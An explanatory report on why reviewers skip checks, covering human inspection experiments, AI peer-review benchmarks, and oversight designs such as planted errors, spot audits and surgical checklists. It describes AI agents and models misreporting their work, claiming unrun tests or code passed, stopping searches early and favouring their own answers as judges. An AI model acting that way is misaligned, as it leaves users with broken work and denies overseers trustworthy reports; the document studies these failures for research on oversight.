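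Further experiments in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) suggest that sharing a check does not always reduce effort. Participants searched noisy images, resembling mammograms, for the letter E. In the first experiment, partners could not see each other's marks, and each searched as thoroughly as people working alone. Together, the two partners found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for one person working alone. Two people searching independently at that 40% rate would have found about 64%.

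In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were accurate until the last quarter of the session, when they disappeared. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors 8.9, but people working alone spent only 7.6. Second inspectors were not significantly worse than people working alone at finding the unmarked letters. The pairs again found far more letters than one person did, 67% in the last quarter.

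Other work that Cymek describes did find loafing when the second reviewer could see the first one's results. In a 2022 experiment with several simultaneous tasks, second reviewers made far fewer checks after seeing that their partner was nearly always right. Reviewers who could not see their partner's results did not check less. In an earlier experiment on checking documents, the second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable.

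Pairs in the 2022 experiments still found more defects than individuals, so a second reviewer can be worth having even if they loaf. But the conditions that encouraged loafing are common in AI oversight. The reviewer sees the AI system's answer first, knows it is usually right, and has other work to do. Hospital nurses who hear a colleague's answer before checking a dose are in a similar position.

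### Which condition mattered most

| Condition changed | Measure | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit, Shaw and Nave | Wrong AI advice rejected | 25% | 28% |
| Bonus and feedback, Shaw and Nave | Wrong AI advice rejected | 20% | 42% |
| Partner monitoring the same system, Cymek and colleagues | Diagnoses each person fully checked | 78% | 59% |
| Robot inspecting first, *Lean back or lean in?* | Robot's missed defects found | 85% | 66% |
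| Partner whose marks are hidden, Cymek | Letters each person found | 40% | 46–50% |

The bonus and feedback together produced the largest change, more than doubling the share of wrong advice people rejected. Having a partner or a robot lowered performance by about 19 percentage points in two experiments but did not lower it in the experiment with hidden marks. The 30-second limit had the smallest effect. These comparisons are rough because only the control-room figures in the table are check rates, and because the effect of any condition depends on its strength. A five-second limit or a $20 bonus per question, for example, might have had a much larger effect.

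Most participants were students or online workers with little at stake. In the Berlin experiments, they received course credit or 15 to 20 euros, and the chemical plant was simulated. A reviewer whose own work or licence depends on the result has more reason to check, so these studies may overstate how many checks professionals skip. But participants knew that researchers were studying them, and most sessions lasted only an hour or two. People may check less over months of unobserved work.

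## AI reviewers: errors caught and checks skipped

An AI reviewer has no other work to finish and no bonus to earn, and its checks cost little. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, at about 30 cents per paper. If an uncaught error costs $100, a check with that price and detection rate pays for itself when more than one paper in 237 contains an error. Two hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour would cost as much as the error.

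A journal could therefore afford to run an AI review on every paper it receives. But a review consists of many smaller checks, such as opening a cited paper or recalculating an average, and the journal does not control which of these the AI system carries out. The system can skip most of them and still return a review that looks complete.

### Which human causes carry over

People's attention fades over a session, but the classifier's performance in Anthropic's test of permission prompts did not decline. It blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and each command was a short, separate task.

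On long tasks, however, a model can stop too early. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on how the model behaved in testing, describes a task where the model was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively and take its time. It ran one search, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped, with 2.43 million tokens (fragments of text) left in its budget. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions, which at that point mentioned running out of tokens. During a long code-optimisation session, the descriptions included "I'm tired, risk of errors increases".

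Anthropic warns that this tool can produce false descriptions, so its descriptions are weak evidence about why the model stopped and no evidence that it feels tired. The model did stop early, according to the log. An AI reviewer can end a search early, as people do when targets are rare, even if boredom isn't the cause.

The prevalence effect may apply less directly to AI reviewers. A model usually starts each review with no memory of earlier ones, so reviewing a thousand sound papers cannot lower its expectation of finding errors, as it might a person's. Training could still leave the model with a high threshold for reporting errors. In the inspection game between two language models, for example, one auditor trained by reward learned to abstain 99.7% of the time. The planted-error tests described below do not resolve this question, because none of them made errors rare.

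Training may also affect how honestly a model reports its checks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that developers may reward working code and finished-looking answers more than honest reports, because honesty is harder to measure. They did not test this explanation.

### A hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak listed 62 kinds of error found in experimental psychology and planted ten errors in each paper by changing and deleting text. The models caught nearly all of his first set, so he replaced it with subtler errors. The scores therefore depend on how hard he made the errors to catch, and do not measure what share of the errors in ordinary papers a model would catch.

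Litvak ran the models in March and June 2026, along with two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Another AI system judged which comments matched a planted error, and he spot-checked some of its decisions.

| System and month of the run | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning (June) | 71 | 51 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning (June) | 66 | 70 | $0.30 |
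| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (March) | 60 | 36 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (June) | 57 | 31 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking (June) | 52 | 23 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March) | 42 | 20 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (June) | 30 | 13 | subscription |

The human referees in the *BMJ* trial found 29% of the major errors in the first paper they reviewed. That trial used different papers and errors, so the gap between 29% and the model's 71% doesn't fairly measure how much better the model is, but the comparison does suggest that the model's score is respectable.

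Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 planted errors, so most of its comments were about something else. Some of those other comments probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but nobody knows how many.

Between them, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had removed information that a careful reader should have asked for. He deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about reporting every measure and exclusion, and none of the systems flagged that they were missing. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

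Missing information is hard for people to notice too, but a referee with a checklist can look for a preregistration statement in seconds. Litvak mentions an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document. The reviewers in his test had only the edited version.

### When six models miss the same errors

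In June 2026, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues ran a similar test on papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*). Their best result came from OpenAIReview, a free program that has a model read a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. With GPT-5.5 it caught 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% when GPT-5.5 read the whole paper at once. Reviewer3 caught 26.5%.

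| Kind of planted error | Caught by OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 85% |
| False claims | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning | 70% |
| Small changes to equations and numbers | 47% |

The AI reviewer most often missed the errors that should take the least effort to check. A reader can often spot a flipped sign or a wrong subscript within a single equation, while finding a flaw in an experiment's design may require reading several pages. Effort seems to explain what people skip better than it explains what this reviewer misses.

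Using more models helped less than it would have if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers ran OpenAIReview with models from six developers, which individually caught between 33% and 71.6% of the errors. Together, the six missed 16.7% of the errors, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if each model's misses were independent of the others'.

Models may miss the same errors because they learned from much of the same text. But some of the planted errors may not have been real errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of them by hand and judged two invalid and five ambiguous. Those seven make up 17.5% of the sample, about the same as the share of planted errors that all six models missed. The doubtful cases were concentrated in changed numbers and claims about data, so they may also explain part of the low score on small changes.

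This benchmark did not measure false alarms either. An AI system generated the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may be skewed towards mistakes that other AI systems can easily detect.

### Cited papers that the reviewer never opened

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that did measure false alarms, and its logs also show some of the checks that the reviewers made. The team planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers posted on 22 April 2026 and 15 machine learning papers posted on 15 July, with up to four errors in each copy. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a number from the cited paper, while a blatant one reversed that paper's conclusion.

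They compared twelve reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which uses separate modules to recalculate numbers, test equations with algebra software and compare claims with the cited papers. The others included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7. Some reviewers received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received detailed instructions based on Skepthical's. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second is for machine learning.

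| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 9% / 16% | 42% / 42% | 19% / 24% | 44% / 56% | 29% / 34% |
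| PaperAudit-Bench | 0% / 0% | 7% / 4% | 2% / 2% | 0% / 4% | 2% / 3% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 4% / 4% | 1% / 2% |

The last two are small models that anyone can download. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 reviews written for machine learning conferences, yet it caught almost no errors, even in machine learning papers. It may have learned the style of a referee's report without learning how to check a paper, although a model of that size might have done badly whatever its training. An editor could not tell from the format of its reviews that they were nearly useless for finding errors.

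Claude Code could download papers from arXiv, but its logs show that it never opened a cited paper during the astrophysics reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues describe this check as offered but not enforced. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code with detailed instructions. This is some of the clearest evidence that an AI reviewer, like a person, can skip a check that takes seconds to start.

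Opening the papers explains only part of the difference, because Skepthical also combines models from three companies. It still missed about half of the citation errors. Unless its software overlooked many of the altered claims, most of these misses were failed checks rather than skipped ones.

In machine learning, Claude Code caught slightly more citation errors than Skepthical. General knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics, and the models also seem to have better knowledge of the machine learning literature. Skipping the lookup does little harm when the reviewer's existing knowledge covers the cited paper, but an organisation using the reviewer would have difficulty telling in advance which papers it covers.

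Detailed instructions made a larger difference than forced lookups. With the same model and tools, Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when given only the one-sentence request and 61% when given the detailed instructions. It just read the paper and replied when given the short request, but the detailed instructions led it to write and run 21 multi-line scripts to check calculations, though it never used the algebra software they encouraged. Like the people who did better when given a bonus and feedback, the reviewer had skills that it did not use when given only the short request.

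Most systems raised few false alarms. On copies without planted errors, less than 9% of each system's comments in astrophysics were clearly false, except for the two small models. In machine learning, the share was between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with detailed instructions. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable. Of those from the leading systems, 30% were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI systems and software made most of these judgments, and a person checked how the benchmark scored detections for only one paper.

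All three benchmarks tested models from the first half of 2026. Newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may catch more.

### Skipped, failed and misreported checks

Coding agents usually check their own work before handing it over, often by running tests. If the agent never runs the tests, it has skipped the check. If it runs them but they miss a bug, the check has failed. If it reports that tests passed when they failed or never ran, it has misreported the check. Only a log of what the agent did can show which happened.

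A check can also run on the wrong thing. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, asks separately whether a check ran properly on the intended version and whether it can tell good work from bad. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, likewise list missing or incomplete verification separately from incorrect verification. In one of their examples, a team of AI agents approved a chess program after confirming that it compiled, although it did not follow the rules of chess.

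Some agents do run their tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall (2026)* studied four coding agents and could read the actions of two, Claude Code and Codex CLI. They ran the test suite, which takes an agent little effort, before their final message in all 288 steps.

Running tests did not guarantee that the work was sound. The same study confirmed 13 cases in which agents claimed more than they had achieved. One agent, OpenCode, reported that its single test had passed, but its program failed all three of the author's hidden tests. An agent that writes its own test can unintentionally make it easy to pass.

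Other agents did skip the last check. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents. Six of the reports on newly built agents contained claims that the record contradicted. In four of them, the builder claimed that code worked or that it had verified it, although the final version had never run. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for two cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had tested. A small edit after the last test could have caused the difference, and running the program once more would have checked the claim.

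### How often agents' reports are wrong

Developers who delegate a long task often read the agent's report instead of its code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 such reports from real programming sessions and compared them with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

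They also classified 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 6% misreported the result of a check, and another 4% misreported what the agent had done or when. In 69%, the agent overstated its success, often after making real changes and running real tests. These shares describe claims that users noticed, and users may notice a broken feature more easily than a test that never ran.

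Several of the cases show how an agent can make a check and still mislead the user about it:

- An agent ran a tool that inspects code for problems but kept only the summary line of its output, then reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error.
- Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.
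- A third agent reported that a fix was running on a live website and that the site was healthy. The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version.

In the last two cases, a manager who counted completed checks would have found nothing wrong. The agent completed the check but concluded something that the check had not established.

Users often have to find AI agents' mistakes themselves. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 programming sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its progress or results. Agents corrected themselves without being challenged in only 3% of the cases where the conversation showed how the problem ended.

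Their method counts only the problems that developers objected to, so it misses false reports that developers accepted without checking. From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes of all kinds became less common relative to the amount of conversation, but the share involving misreporting rose. Agents' coding may have improved faster than their reporting, or developers may have become more alert to false reports.

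The two studies also overlap, because Yang and colleagues drew their sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of public logs that Tang and colleagues used too. Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues could attribute to a model. The 37% is therefore mainly evidence about one company's models and about developers willing to publish their logs.

After a challenge, the median case took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded work by the agent. The average work time was 12.7 minutes because a few cases took much longer. These figures leave out the time users spent discovering that something was wrong.

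An AI reviewer with access to the log can find most of these claims. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in a report, it flagged 60% of those human annotators had identified. When they had it check each claim against a list of common problems, it flagged 87% and raised fewer false alarms. As with Claude Code's reviews of scientific papers, the model did much less than it could when the request was vague.

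### Laboratory tests of honest reporting

Some models have claimed to run checks they had no means of running. In 2025 Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. The model is now old, but the behaviour has not disappeared.

Anthropic tested whether models invent results by giving them 500 prompts that asked them to run code, read a file or query a database without the tools to do so. Claude Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 95%. Anthropic had chosen prompts on which an earlier model invented results, so the failure rates of 13% and 5% are not estimates for ordinary use, but they show that a more recent model can invent results more often than an older one. A later Anthropic system card similarly describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under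 pressure than recent Claude models, for example when it is instructed to make a claim it knows to be false.

In another test, Anthropic gave models records of programming work containing clear failures and asked for a summary. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better, though slightly worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic had again selected difficult cases, in which the model that did the original work had misled the user.

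Mythos 5 also found all the flaws that Anthropic had planted in a set of data-analysis tasks, but it did not always fix them. In one task, 2 of 42 people had no recorded age and the existing program counted them as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change. Mythos 5 called the zeros a convention, kept them in its own calculation, and told the user that they lowered the results, so a user who read that far could fix the error.

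*Truthgate* (2026), a small study from outside the large laboratories, is more reassuring. It gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, programming tasks whose tests the model could not honestly pass. In 36 attempts, the model never hid a failure. It sometimes edited the test or submitted unfinished work as done, but it disclosed this in its report. With so few attempts, the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%, and the tasks were much shorter than real projects.

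### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's work, and sometimes a model judges its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight models' answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured itself, even those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Neither the order of the answers nor being told which model had written them explained the bias.

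AI judges' bias towards their own answers is hard to measure, because a judge that prefers its own answer may be right that it is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate this bias from real differences in quality, and also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like themselves. To separate bias from quality, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge with people and with unrelated judges, and finds that most judges still favour answers from their own model or related models.

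The same tendency appears in models that judge answers about images. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the models tested favoured their own answers to some degree. Among models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, 9 of the 12 scores that one model gave another were biased in the other's favour.

These studies measured rankings and scores, not missed errors. A judge that ranks its own answer a place too high might still report an obvious bug in it, and favouritism has little effect when a program either passes a test or fails. It matters more when the reviewer has to decide whether a doubtful step is bad enough to report, because favouring familiar work would then act like a higher threshold for reporting errors.

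### The person who submits the review

A human referee can also delegate a review to a model. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to respond to authors' replies. In November 2025 Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

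Neither figure measures how often referees skip checks, because a referee may read a paper carefully and then ask a model to write up the notes, and detection software can make mistakes. Still, we would expect the link with deadlines if some referees use models to avoid work they have no time to do.

An AI-written review may find more technical errors than the referee would have, but say less about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea is new. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments on 70 machine learning papers with the official reviewers' comments. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole.

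The conference may also lose the benefit of having several referees. Litvak ran the models on the same papers three times and found that repeated runs of one model caught no additional errors. If four referees give a paper to the same model, the editor receives four reviews but may get little more checking than from one. The editor would probably also take their agreement as independent confirmation.

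Some journals and conferences use AI reviewers openly instead. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process. An editor who knows that a model wrote a review can at least ask a person to make the judgments that the model tends to miss.

### The person who reads the comments

When an AI reviewer finds an error, somebody still has to read the comment, decide whether it is right and correct the work. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 without reasoning produced an average of 70 comments per paper. At two minutes each, reading and judging them would take 2 hours and 20 minutes, longer than the *BMJ* referees spent on an entire review.

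Pooling reviewers makes the problem worse. The eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Reading them all at the same pace would take about 12 hours per paper. Someone who read a random half of GPT-5.5's comments would find about 33 of the 66 errors it caught, unless several comments mentioned the same error.

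Software can merge duplicates and put the most serious comments first, but a shorter list can leave out real errors. Reviewer3 made only 13 comments per paper and caught 30 errors. Fewer comments don't always mean fewer errors caught, though, since GPT-5.5 made fewer comments with high reasoning than without it and caught more errors.

Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence of what people do with the comments. They put OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, on a public website and collected 1,360 reviews over 13 weeks. Users saw 27,587 comments, about 20 per review. They voted on 2.5% and marked 4.9% as resolved.

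These percentages also don't measure how often authors checked the comments. An author can read every comment and correct the paper without clicking anything, and the researchers did not track whether papers changed. Some users also seem to have marked comments as resolved just to dismiss them, since users marked 41% of the comments they disliked as resolved but only 24% of those they liked.

Users marked at least one comment as resolved on only 109 of the 1,100 papers, but on those papers they marked half of the comments as resolved on average. A minority of users evidently worked through their reviews, while the rest left no record of whether they had read theirs.

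Authors had some reason to be impatient. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the 283 comments that users disliked, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. It labelled 39% as false alarms, 17% as trivial and 15% as unreasonable demands for detail. But it labelled 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed. If those labels are right, the AI reviewer made the check and found a problem in each of these cases, but the author rejected the finding.

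### Judging whether research is any good

The checks in these benchmarks, such as whether a cited paper supports a claim or whether a total matches its parts, have fairly definite answers. Organisations that want AI systems to supervise research also need them to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, which is a different kind of task.

AI reviewers can somewhat distinguish better papers from worse ones when the difference in quality is large. Nguyen and colleagues paired papers that had done very well on measures such as citations or review scores with papers that had done badly. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The figure fell to 66% when papers that a conference had singled out for praise were paired with papers it had rejected. Guessing would give 50%. All the papers dated from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have learned something about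 their reputations in training.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a closer and more useful judgment by giving models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and comparing their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would do so 77% of the time. A model choosing at random would score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs 95% of the time, so even the best result was only weak evidence of any ability.

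Newer models did not improve on this. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* describes Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the test, in which two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance may be bad luck rather than a consistent preference for worse proposals.

A model can read two proposals and choose one in seconds, at very little cost, but this is not a cheap check because the models tested could not do it reliably. Experts sometimes disagree on the answer, and no database contains it. To find out whether the model chose well, someone has to study both proposals, and may have to wait until the research is done.

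## Trials of ways to get checks made

An organisation can reward reviewers for checking, make checks harder to skip, or hand the checks to a machine. People have tried all three, mostly outside AI, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

### Fake threats in real baggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so they come to expect none and cannot learn from the ones they miss. Threat image projection is meant to solve both problems by adding a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, then telling the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports also use the results to enforce a minimum standard. Under EU rules, a screener who catches too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning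 to work.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. That is far better than the leaked result of the American undercover tests, but those tests covered the whole checkpoint, not just the X-ray image. The study did not compare these screeners with others who work without projected threats, so the 88% does not show that the method improves detection.

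The 88% may also overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because some projected threats look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, 34% showed either a visual flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to recognise pasted images could score well and still miss a real bomb. But the raters had just had an hour of training on these flaws, and they thought only 14% of the images looked artificial overall.

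An employer could plant errors among AI outputs in the same way. If real errors occur once in 1,000 outputs, adding one planted error for every 50 outputs would make errors about 20 times as common and increase the reviewing work by only 2%. But the planted errors would have to resemble the AI system's own mistakes, and the employer could plant only the kinds of mistake it had thought of.

### Paying verifiers to catch deliberate errors

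Blockchain designers have planted errors to counter the verifier's dilemma, in which each verifier leaves the checking to others. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described a system that does this, Truebit, in 2017. It lets people run large computations outside a blockchain. A participant called a solver posts an answer, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it. The two sides then narrow their dispute to a single step, which the blockchain can recompute.

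Truebit makes solvers submit a wrong answer at random times unknown to verifiers, and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it, so that verifiers keep checking even when solvers are nearly always right.

Suppose a check costs $1 and always finds an error, and one answer in 1,000 contains a forced error. A lone verifier gains by checking every answer if the jackpot is more than $1,000, even if solvers never make a mistake of their own. In the single-reviewer model, by contrast, the reviewer stops checking once real errors become rare enough.

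The jackpot has to be larger if several verifiers check. Truebit halves each winner's payment for every additional winner, so that one person cannot earn more by posing as several. If three verifiers catch the same error, each receives a quarter of the jackpot, which must then exceed $4,000 for all three to keep checking. At that level the system pays out $3,000 for every 1,000 answers, the same amount the verifiers spend on their 3,000 checks, and somebody has to provide that money.

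In 2019 the computer scientist Ed Felten proposed attention challenges to make verifiers prove that they did the work. Before the result of a computation is public, each verifier receives a puzzle whose solution depends on the result and on the verifier's own secret key. The solution determines whether the verifier must respond. Usually no response is due, which keeps costs down, but a verifier who stays silent when one is due loses a deposit. Verifiers who don't know the result cannot tell whether they must respond, but they could get it from a friend instead of computing it.

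Both designs are supported by payoff calculations like the one above, not by records of what verifiers did. Both also work only for tasks with one exact answer that a computer can establish. A looser version for human reviewers would ask for something they could learn only by making the check, such as the sentence in a cited case that supports the lawyer's point, but a reviewer could ask a language model to find that sentence.

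### Random spot checks

Checking a random sample takes less work than checking everything, and may be enough to keep people honest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* with two AI agents running on GPT-4.1. One played a trader who proposed trades, with up to four claims about each, such as that the trade stayed within a risk limit. The other played a risk manager who audited proposals at random.

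When the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, at most 1.2% of approved trades broke the rules. The figure was 0.6% when each audit covered only one of the four claims. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a spot check was enough to discipline the trader.

Their other results cast doubt on this. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the rules even when the risk manager audited nothing. The audits that covered a single claim never found a problem. According to the paper's own model, if we ignore the small cost of writing an explanation, a trader gains by misreporting unless

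p × (V + L) ≥ V

where p is the chance of detection, V is the gain from getting a bad trade approved, and L is the penalty if caught. In the standard setting V was 1 and L was 2, so p had to be at least a third, which a 30% audit rate cannot reach. When the researchers raised V to 2 and cut L to 1, p had to be two-thirds, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the rules. Something other than the audits must have kept the figure low. One likely reason is that the risk manager rejected borderline proposals that lacked clear claims. Another is that about half of the proposals were borderline cases that the researchers had designed to comply with the rules.

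The simulation also assumes a perfect auditor, who carries out every audit that comes up and always learns the truth. The check rate and detection rate are therefore inputs, so the simulation can show how a producer responds to audits but not whether a reviewer would carry them out.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested spot checks on reviewers in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

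This is strong evidence that an organisation can make unreliable reviewers much more reliable. The researchers changed several things at once, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the spot checks and how much from stopping factories from choosing and paying their auditors.

### Interfaces that delay the answer

People who see an AI system's answer first often look for reasons to agree with it. Some designers try to prevent this with interface features called cognitive forcing functions, which make users do something before they see the answer.

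VArify, the system for checking a chatbot's answers about food and disease, first shows a summary of the evidence. It shows the answer only after the user ticks a box certifying that they have reviewed the evidence and looked for errors. Lee and colleagues added this step after watching five students use a simpler version. One student skipped verification when an answer matched their expectations, and another accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

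Six food researchers then tried the new version, and the team saw users inspect the evidence before revealing the answer. The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the box made them do it. A user can tick the box in a second without reading anything. Lee and colleagues expect people to start bypassing trivial interruptions, so they put useful evidence on the screen during the pause.

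In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though people still accepted many. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be less effective for the reviewers who most need them.

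Making people commit to an answer first can also lead them to reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI system. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They did not take longer over the cases.

The extra time matters more when each check is short. Waiting 30 seconds at each of 50 permission prompts would add 25 minutes to a programming session, and most users would probably switch the feature off.

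A more basic limitation of asking for an independent answer is that reviewers can't always produce one. A radiologist can read an X-ray before seeing the AI system's report, but a reviewer can't write a 10,000-line program before looking at the AI system's. If they could, they would gain little from delegating the work. Showing the evidence first, as VArify does, avoids this problem, but users can still skim it.

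### Surgical checklists

Checklists are meant for people who forget a step or assume that a colleague has done it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Going through the list takes a few minutes.

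Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff carried out all six basic safety steps for 34% of patients before the change and 57% afterwards. The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time may explain part of the change in these results.

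A much larger test followed in Ontario, which from 2010 required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals (2009) | 1.5% | 0.8% |
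| Deaths, Ontario (2014) | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight hospitals (2009) | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario (2014) | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That rules out an improvement like the one in 2009, when deaths nearly halved, but not a smaller one that would still save many lives.

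Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that the checklist probably failed in Ontario because staff did not really use it. The hospitals reported using it in well over 90% of operations, but such reports can be badly wrong. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance, and found that teams completed an average of about 4 of the 13 items. In British hospitals, Sharon Pickering and colleagues (2013) saw teams attempt the checks before the incision in 87% of operations and the final checks in 9%.

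If Leape is right, the two results are consistent. Suppose that proper use of the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the 2009 study, and that perfunctory use has no effect. The requirement would then produce the 8% fall seen in Ontario if it led to proper use in about an additional 18% of operations.

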